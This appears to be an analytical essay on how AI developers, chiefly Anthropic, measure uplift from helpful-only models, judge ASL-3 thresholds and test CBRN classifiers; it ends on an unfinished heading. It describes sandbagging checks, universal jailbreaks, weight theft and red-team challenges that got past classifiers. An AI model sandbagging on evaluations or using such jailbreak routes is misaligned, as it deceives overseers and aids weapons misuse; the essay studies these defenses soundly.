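# Measuring the uplift of a helpful-only AI model to decide what safeguards it needs

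## Helpful-only models, uplift and baselines

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Before release, some companies also test a helpful-only model, a version of the same model trained to answer every request, without the refusal training. They do this to estimate uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task that comes from using the model. If the uplift on a dangerous task is large, or the developer cannot show that it is small, the developer's own policy may require stronger safeguards. These include refusal training, monitoring, account bans, limits on who gets access, and classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

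Much of the published work concerns biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for this. A viral attack could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardized materials and equipment may have lowered barriers that once stopped people without anyone enforcing them. Anthropic also noted that every safety framework leading AI companies had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

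### Why developers test a model that does not refuse

A model that refuses a question scores zero on it, as does a model that doesn't know the answer, so a refusal gives a tester very little information about capability. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, describes three tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons where later versions scored lower than earlier ones because of high refusal rates. The helpful-only version did not refuse, and scored highly. If Anthropic had tested only the versions with safety training, it would have recorded the change in refusal rate as a loss of capability.

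The hidden capability matters because refusals can fail. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that the model answers instead of refusing, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. An attacker can also steal the model's parameters, or weights, which gives them the model without the classifiers and account checks around it, and they can retrain it until it stops refusing. Both methods give the attacker something close to the helpful-only model.

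### Making a helpful-only version, and its limits

A language model first learns from a very large amount of text. Further training then turns it into an assistant, which for Opus 4.6 was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. To get a helpful-only version, the developer leaves out or removes the harmlessness training. Anthropic did this at several points in the training run, so it had several helpful-only snapshots to compare with the release candidate and the snapshots that had full safety training. Some snapshots did better on CBRN tasks and others on cyber or autonomy tasks, so Anthropic ran its automated CBRN tests on many of them and reported the highest score any reached.

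Trials with human participants take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. It then argued from the automated scores that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. But Anthropic also reported that the automated tests for its higher CBRN threshold were largely saturated. This weakens the argument, because when two snapshots both score near the top of a test, their scores are little evidence of how much they differ in capability.

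A helpful-only version can also score below what the model is able to do. It may still refuse some requests, or it might underperform on purpose when it detects a test of a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for both in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. If an evaluation had been run on a helpful-only version, the researchers sampled only that version's transcripts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each transcript a sandbagging score, which covered refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and signs of considering any of these, and a general score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed the grader's response if the sandbagging score was above zero or the general score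 was at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It called the check lightweight, which seems fair because nobody read the transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 passed as clean.

Anthropic then looked for tasks on which the model had become worse during training. It flagged a task if an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. Eight of roughly 200 tasks met this test. Three were the CBRN tasks with the refusals, two were AI research tasks where scores were already near the ceiling, and one was a cyber task on which the model behaved oddly in short contexts. The other two were CBRN tasks with hardly any refusals. Anthropic had no clear explanation for these, but after a cursory look it attributed the drop to harmless variation. It conceded that the check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words.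 The check could also miss sandbagging that was already present in the earliest snapshot, since scores would not then decline.

A more ordinary problem is weak elicitation, where testers fail to find the prompts, tools and software that get the best performance from the model. On one AI research task, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental set-up as with Anthropic's standard one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. A helpful-only score is best read as a lower bound on the model's capability, which may be higher by an unknown amount.

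### Uplift, marginal risk and residual risk

How much danger a model adds depends on both its capability and the tools people already have. The baseline is the set of tools a person is assumed to have without the model. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have either another model or only the baseline tools.

Suppose 10% of participants complete a task with the internet alone, and 25% complete it with the internet and a helpful-only model. The uplift is then a factor of 2.5, or 15 percentage points. These two measures can lead to different decisions. Suppose that on a second, harder task, 1% succeed with the internet alone and 4% succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is now a factor of four, but only 3 percentage points. A developer who adds safeguards at a threefold increase would act on the second task but not the first, while one who adds them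 at a ten-point increase would act only on the first.

The difference is closer to what a developer wants to know about harm. If 100 people attempt each task, the model adds 15 successes on the first and three on the second. In general, with *N* attempts, an average harm *H* per success, and success rates *p*₀ at baseline and *p*₁ with the model, the added harm is

*N* × *H* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

provided that the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm each success does. That added harm is the marginal risk, the risk the model adds over the baseline. The ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ has its own appeal, since the task in a trial usually stands in for something much harder, and a tester may hope that the proportion carries over even though the absolute rates do not. But the ratio behaves badly at both ends. When the baseline is near zero, one lucky participant can halve it: two successes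 among 50 people in the control group instead of one. When the baseline is 50%, the ratio can never exceed two, however good the model is.

Uplift is also harder to interpret because many trials grade written plans on a scale instead of counting successes. In a creative biology trial of Opus 4.6, participants with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but the experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. A score can double while the probability of success stays close to zero, and Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into uplift in the world.

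Residual risk is the marginal risk that remains once safeguards are on. If only 12% succeed with the safeguarded model in the first example, the uplift falls from 15 points to 2. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use the same subtraction in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They estimate the risk without the AI assistant, with a "pre-mitigation" assistant (their name for the helpful-only model), and with safeguards in place, then report the last estimate minus the first. They also account for how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt.

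### From the threat model to the test of the safeguards

Measuring uplift is one step in a longer series of decisions, and the result depends on choices the developer makes before anyone runs a trial.

Evaluators first choose a threat model, which specifies who might do harm and by what route. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of protections it first applied in May 2025, addresses misuse by individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons concerns state programmes with moderate resources. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A model might help one of these actors a great deal and another hardly at all, so results for "novices" in different studies are not directly comparable.

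The measured uplift depends on the baseline, and three are in use: the internet alone, the tools available in 2023, and today's open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Anthropic used the internet in its planning trial of Claude Opus 4 because it was the most easily accessible alternative. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it measured success against the tools of 2023, the year it first published its safety policy. If 20% of participants in the invented example could succeed with an open-weight model, the same 25% success rate would be an uplift of 5 percentage points instead of 15. An open-weight baseline rises with each stronger release, while a 2023 baseline stays fixed, and developers disagree about which is right.

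A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic separates rule-out evaluations, where a low score shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, where a high score is evidence that it has crossed one. On one set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant that more evidence was needed. A model that scores above a rule-out limit may still be below the threshold, but that test can no longer show that it is. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer weighed all the evidence together to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

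The threshold then leads to a safeguard requirement. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it put its real-time classifiers on models for which it could not rule out meaningful uplift to threat actors. Under a rule like this, uncertainty about uplift is enough reason for a developer to add safeguards.

Last, the developer tests the safeguarded system. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long this takes. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the helpful-only model's. The helpful-only model thus also serves as the standard for judging how much help the safeguards withhold. If the estimated risk still exceeds its limit, the developer does not release the model.

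### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union has written parts of this chain into guidance. Providers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. Their testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant misuse actors. Evaluation teams get adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". Signatories also report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with mitigations in place compares with the risk when the model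 is fully elicited.

The provider chooses the level of acceptable risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the provider has to set it in advance. The description of CBRN risk in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, but does not specify which tools to use as the baseline. The Code does use an open-weight baseline when it exempts a model from the commitment to protect models against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

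The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to catastrophic risk, which under the statute includes expert-level assistance with CBRN weapons. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes an exemption for information that a model outputs in substantially the same form as a publicly available source. This exemption in effect makes public information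 the baseline, but SB 53 does not require an uplift trial or set a numerical threshold for unacceptable uplift.

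## The Claude Opus 4 bioweapons planning trial

The EU and California leave developers to decide how much uplift is too much. Anthropic published its own figures in February 2025 and applied them that May to two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The uplift measured for Opus 4 was below the level Anthropic had called acceptable. Anthropic still released it under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

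### The trial and its scores

According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, as a hypothetical adversary might. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. They used it through the Claude.ai site, where they could turn on a research tool and extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Anthropic let participants use any software but gave them no guidance on how to use it. Two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

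The control group averaged 25% ± 13 points, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control score and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants made critical failures, but Anthropic added in September 2025 that those with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer.

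### Where the limits came from

Anthropic judged these results against two limits. An uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Both limits come from the February 2025 system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before that model's trial, Anthropic had registered a simpler test, in which an average score of 80% among people using the model would indicate ASL-3 capability and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. After further threat analysis, Anthropic arrived at the figures of 5 and 2.8, which it framed as limits for a "real-world" uplift trial.

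Neither card includes the analysis. Anthropic says it estimates success rates for the whole process with and without an AI model, and uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from a trial result. The two limits may come from that probabilistic model, but without its inputs, outsiders can't tell why the acceptable level is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

The upper limit of fivefold uplift may also have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out for the research organization Epoch AI that five times the control score of 25% would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold uplift in this trial. Anthropic gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed that raw uplift is the gain divided by the score with the model,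 which would give Opus 4 about 0.6. On that definition, a raw uplift of 0.8 equals a fivefold uplift, so it was out of reach too, as it would have been if raw uplift meant the plain difference between the two scores. Perhaps the 0.8 was the 80% average score from February under a new name. In that case a model could reach it, and Opus 4 fell 17 points short.

Only the 2.8 limit could affect the decision. It corresponds to an average score of about 70%, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%. Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

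The group sizes given in the cards are one reason to treat an uplift of 2.53 as too close to the limit of 2.8. Anthropic did not define its ± figures, but if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift from Opus 4 runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was under the limit. The trial is better evidence that Claude helped people write higher-scoring plans, because a gap of 38 points is very unlikely to be chance if the ± figures are standard deviations.

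The other is the rubric. In the February trials, contractors scored 24% without a model and 50% with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1 times. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 limit. Anthropic did not describe the revision, and the limit stayed at 2.8 even though the ratios had changed.

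### The other evidence

The planning trial was one of several tests of whether the models had reached ASL-3. The table gives five of the results, with the limit Anthropic set for each.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8× or less | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% counts towards it | 83% | 55% |
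| Virology task 2 | As for task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory biology benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Near human level on three |

In the virology tasks, the model worked alone with software tools through a long process that included design work and laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the 80% threshold on the first task. This is the only result in the table that crossed its threshold into the range of concern, though it was the best of five attempts. Anthropic said the two virology results raised its level of concern.

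Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning helpful-only and standard versions of the models. The test had no numerical threshold; instead, Anthropic asked the specialists whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the acquisition pathway, while Sonnet 4 showed some improvement, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

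Other results were less informative. On the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity group SecureBio, experts average 22.1%, which Anthropic used as its limit. Both new models exceeded it, but so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so exceeding the limit did not distinguish them from a model that Anthropic had released under weaker safeguards. Anthropic called the test saturated, which Ho and Berg thought was probably a mistake because the best score by any model was then 43.8%. Results on the knowledge questions suggested that the new models were safe, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. It had reported 17 better-than-expert answers for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and 18 for the same model in May.

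Anthropic did not publish a formula for combining these results. When it summarized why Opus 4 was more worrying than its predecessor, it listed the virus acquisition tasks, the red-teaming and better use of tools, but not the planning trial. The trial seems to have been one reason among several, and perhaps not the main one. The tests were also not fully independent, because Deloitte graded the plans, did the red-teaming, helped develop the virology tasks and wrote the knowledge questions. If its specialists misjudged which step is hardest for a novice, the mistake could affect all four.

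### A rule that asks for proof of safety

Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. When it launched the model, Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

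Anthropic called the decision precautionary, and noted that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it was not sure a model needed one. This makes the decision sound more optional than the rule does, since the policy required ASL-3 if Anthropic could not establish that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic also began making the decision before it had the Opus 4 results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before a model required them and to start improving them early. Anthropic might therefore have released Opus 4 with the same protections even if the scores in the planning trial had been much lower.

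The rule required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 was safe enough without ASL-3 protections, and a trial of this size couldn't do that. If the rule had required safeguards only after Anthropic showed that a model was dangerous, Opus 4 would probably have been released under the older ASL-2 protections, since its uplift was 2.53 against an upper limit of 5 and every plan had critical failures. Noise in the measurement therefore counts against the developer, which has a reason to run larger and harder tests if it wants to avoid the safeguards. ASL-3 added real-time classifiers and tighter security for the model's weights, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if later testing placed Opus 4 below the threshold.

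There is a good argument for putting the burden there, because an unnecessary classifier uses computing power and blocks some legitimate questions, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. The drawback is that a developer may be unable to rule out the need for safeguards simply because its tests have become too easy. Ho and Berg point out that a poor benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous. As models improve, a developer with no harder tests will end up putting safeguards on all its strongest models, including any that would have been safe without them.

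How strict the rule is depends on how the developer interprets "sufficiently far below", which has no numerical definition. For example, Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and released it under ASL-2, partly because Deloitte's red-teamers found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the planning trial used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. Both virology scores were also above 50%, in the range where Anthropic's own scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic responded that Sonnet 4 was below the level that would rule ASL-3 in, which is a weaker claim than ruling it out. The company planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

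The trial's support for this decision also depends on the undefined ± figures. If they are standard deviations, a rough interval for Sonnet 4's uplift is 1.2 to 2.5, safely under the limit of 2.8. If they are standard errors, the interval extends well past the limit. A mistake about Sonnet 4 would have been more dangerous than one about Opus 4 because Sonnet 4 was released with weaker safeguards, though Opus 4 got most of the outside attention. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that companies usually don't explain why their models' results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. This criticism applies more to Sonnet 4 than to Opus 4.

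Perrigo noted a more basic weakness. The policy was voluntary, Anthropic judged its own compliance, and the only penalty for breaking the policy was possible damage to the company's reputation.

### Plans, steps and baselines

Participants only wrote plans. Anthropic acknowledged that a written trial is a much weaker proxy than a real-world trial, since it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It still applied a limit similar to the one it had derived for a real-world trial, and called this conservative. That holds if a model helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, because the uplift in practice would then be lower than the uplift on paper.

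But the ratio of scores can also understate how much a model raises the chance of success. A rubric gives partial credit, while an actual project may fail if a single step fails. In a hypothetical project with ten necessary steps, a person who has a 25% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, has about a one in a million chance of getting all ten right. At 63% per step, the chance is about one in a hundred. The score has risen 2.5 times and the chance of success about ten thousand times. If the model instead helps with nine steps but the tenth remains impossible, the score rises by almost as much while the chance of success stays at zero. Anthropic's count of critical failures helps because it reveals errors that an average can hide. However, every participant made such failures, so the trial gives no direct estimate of how much the model raised anyone's chance of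 success.

A written plan may also be unable to test the hardest step in developing a bioweapon. Ho and Berg discuss two objections from people who doubt that language models add much biological risk. One is that laboratory work depends on skills learned by doing. The other is that an attacker needs well-equipped facilities, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Anthropic's trial didn't directly test hands-on skills or access to facilities, although the rubric may have covered how to gain that access. Ho and Berg think the first objection is somewhat overstated, because virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles. They answer the second by noting that quite a lot of people already have access to such facilities. Anthropic reported a similar disagreement among the experts it surveyed, and its one small laboratory pilot had found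 no uplift.

The control group had only the internet, but by May 2025 a real attacker could also have used other companies' chatbots or an open-weight model. The trial did not measure how much Opus 4 added to those tools, and that uplift would probably have been smaller. For a rough comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53 on the updated rubric. If the two control groups were comparable, people with Opus 4 scored about 1.65 times as high as people with the earlier model.

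Other features of the design could have made the uplift look too small. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift trials on chemical and biological tasks. Several said participants often use the AI less than researchers expect, and most thought a trial meant to measure a model's maximum capability should include training in AI tools or recruit people who already know them. Anthropic gave its participants no such guidance. Participants in an internet-only group can also encounter AI unintentionally, through search engines and AI-written pages, or cheat by using a chatbot after hours, and either would raise the control group's score. However, many interviewees found planning exercises "highly dubious" as a proxy for realistic threats.

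### What outsiders could check

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight companies and found that most of the tests without a public description were impossible to assess. For the planning trial, Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. It is reasonable to withhold a detailed rubric for a weapons plan because it could help an attacker, but the range of scores would reveal nothing useful. Ho and Berg argued that fear of misuse could not explain all the omissions. They also noted that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, which is a reason to trust outside evaluators more.

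Overall, they still judged that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the existing evaluations made it plausible that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, though they did not give strong evidence of it. Evidence too weak to show that Opus 4 was dangerous could justify ASL-3 only because the burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe.

The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

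McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, in August 2025. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how it is graded, how testers got the best performance from the model, the human baseline and how the developer interpreted the results. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. The first version applies to benchmarks, not trials with people, so the planning trial has no STREAM score. However, McCaslin and colleagues singled out that trial as one whose value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine its method.

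They also gave provisional advice for reporting uplift trials, and the system card follows part of it. Anthropic stated the size of the groups, where the participants came from, which models and tools they had, and that the safeguards were off. It did not describe their education or experience with AI, how it paid or motivated them, or how it checked that the control group stayed away from chatbots. It also did not say whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to Claude. The grading involved judgement, and graders who expect the model to help may score its users more generously.

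In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the benchmarks in three reports from spring 2025. The best benchmark at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for the Claude 4 models, 11 of 20 for OpenAI's o3, and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three included an example question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

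The missing conditions matter most for a rule like Anthropic's. Reed and colleagues credited the company with publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it had not explained how the combined results would raise or lower its judgement of risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell what scores would have led Anthropic to rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, or to stop ruling it out for Sonnet 4. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers publish a non-binding, indicative set of results in advance.

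Anthropic returned to the trial in its September 2025 post on biological risk, which did not mention Epoch AI or STREAM. Anthropic agreed that written trials are imperfect proxies, but argued that the results showed AI could plausibly give a non-expert attacker better help than the internet could. It announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study, which would address the objection about hands-on skill. The post did not include the rubric or the analysis behind the 2.8 limit.

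## The classifier requirement for Claude Opus 4

Because Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 capability in Claude Opus 4, it had to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it for CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, released in redacted form in May 2025, argues that the company met this requirement. The main protection is a set of real-time classifiers.

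### A standard without a number

Anthropic read the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It did not set a numerical target for its safeguards, reasoning that nobody has solid statistics on people using AI to build such weapons, so nobody can confidently estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the expected damage. It rejected stricter readings, under which it would have to guard against every path, however unlikely, or stop every attempt on the main ones. Its policy already provided for monitoring and quick repairs, which suggested to Anthropic that the policy did not require perfect defences.

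That is a fair answer to a demand for perfection, but a wide range of safeguards might count as a significant obstacle. As with the capability tests, outsiders can't tell which result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic did give one concrete comparison. When it first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it had promised to change that. A developer could keep this promise and still leave more risk than many people would accept, so Clymer and colleagues try to calculate the risk instead.

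In a footnote, Anthropic defined the harm it wanted to prevent as the harm that highly capable AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools they had in 2023. This baseline did not affect any of the scores, because Anthropic's tests of the safeguards compared blocked or jailbroken answers with helpful-only answers, and its one human trial used internet search as the control.

### From a novice's needs to universal jailbreaks

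Biosecurity specialists stressed to Anthropic that most of the ways AI could add to CBRN risk involve long processes and repeated interactions. After consulting them, Anthropic expected the most serious projects to take weeks or months, and a person without training to need dozens of answers along the way. It therefore did not design its ASL-3 measures to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

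*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the classifiers, explains that novices need reliable answers because they usually can't check a scientific claim. They also need help with nearly every question that comes up, in enough detail to act on. A universal jailbreak that preserves most of the model's ability meets these conditions, but a jailbreak that works on only one question, or that makes the model's answers vague and error-prone, does not.

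Sharma and colleagues illustrated the effect of partial protection with a multi-step process. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If partial answers are never enough, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues called the calculation illustrative, and it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. An attacker who could retry a blocked question with a better method would have much better odds.

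Anthropic then had to make effective universal jailbreaks hard to find and quickly remove any that people found. Refusal training alone could not do this. In automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts with refusal training alone and over 95% with classifiers added. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

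To train these classifiers, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it permits and forbids. A helpful-only model produces sample requests and answers for each kind, and software translates, paraphrases and disguises them to create more examples. Anthropic then trains one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers as the model writes them. The second can stop an answer partway through. When Opus 4 launched, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

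The other measures mostly deal with jailbreaks that get past the classifiers. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, paid outside firms to search forums and black markets, and used slower classifiers to look for misuse in past conversations. It also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could add days. The repair also made the classifier worse for legitimate users, with false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

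### The helpful-only model as a yardstick

Like Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic grades a jailbroken answer by comparing it with the helpful-only model's answer, because someone who gets past a classifier may receive anything from full instructions to a few vague paragraphs.

In the procedure Sharma and colleagues describe, a helpful-only model answers each forbidden question several times, and a language model turns the details that often recur into a rubric for that question. A language-model grader then counts how many of those details appear in a red-teamer's answer. The answer qualifies as harmful if it has at least 50% of the average number in the helpful-only answers. If that average is eight, for example, four details are enough. Anthropic used the same 50% cut-off in its automated tests of the Opus 4 classifiers.

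This yardstick measures how closely an answer resembles the helpful-only model's answers, not how useful it is. If the helpful-only model tends to repeat a mistake, the mistake can become a point on the rubric. Half of the details might include the one that a novice could not have worked out alone, or only background found in any textbook. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their rubrics did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from information someone could act on.

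People can also game a rubric. The best entries in Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming exercise often scored well because their answers were very long. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. In 2026 Anthropic noted that the field had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and published an early draft of a severity scale.

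### What the red-teamers achieved

Anthropic's evidence came from two large red-teaming exercises on earlier classifiers and from automated tests of the version it planned to release.

In the first exercise, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten CBRN questions. About 183 people actively took part, submitting 113 reports over roughly 4,700 hours (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400). None answered all ten questions, even at half the helpful-only level of detail, and none answered more than five at the full level. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to release.

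The second exercise was a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post on the results, reports that only one of the four had a clearly universal jailbreak and that a second had a borderline one. The other two answered every question without a method that met Anthropic's definition of universal. The distinction would matter little to someone who only needed the eight answers, though it helps in understanding the classifiers' weaknesses.

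The challenge was easier than real misuse in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer had enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Participants relied heavily on this feedback, needing at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. Even those who had answered seven questions spent at least three more hours on the eighth. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though in normal use it could have repaired them.

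In other ways the challenge was harder than real misuse. It lasted only a week, and all four successes came in the last two days, so more people might have succeeded with more time. Fifty hours is also a small part of a project that lasts months. The fifty-hour figure is more reassuring if the attacker is a novice who can't do the work of a skilled red-teamer, unless a skilled person is willing to share the result.

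Anthropic also reported that jailbroken answers contained less information than helpful-only ones. The average scores of jailbroken answers that passed add up to 38.7 points over the eight questions, about 69% of the 55.95 points for helpful-only answers. The gap is weak evidence of how good a jailbreak can get, because on six of the questions the jailbroken average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark, as one would expect if participants moved on as soon as they passed. Anthropic thought this probably explained much of the gap. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones, at 4.8 against 4.4.

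Neither exercise tested the classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. They also covered biological weapons, while the public challenge had asked only about chemical ones. Anthropic warned that the released classifiers might be less robust than the earlier results implied.

The automated tests partly addressed this gap. For one test, Anthropic collected past attacks that had extracted at least half of the helpful-only detail from an early system. The previous classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. For another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 questions written by a biology expert to produce about 10,000 examples. It left out any technique that made a question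 too complicated for the helpful-only model to answer. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the examples.

These are high scores against attacks that Anthropic already had. But the remaining 0.3% is about 30 examples out of 10,000, and their risk depends on how they are distributed. The same percentage could come from 30 unrelated failures, which would be of little use to an attacker, or from one technique that worked on most of the 25 questions, which would be a universal jailbreak. Fixed tests also don't cover attackers who learn from each blocked attempt and try something new.

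Anthropic also checked how much of the subject its classifiers covered. The classifiers blocked every question from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected them to block every question in the two benchmarks, because both leave out the most dangerous material.

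### An uplift trial through a jailbreak

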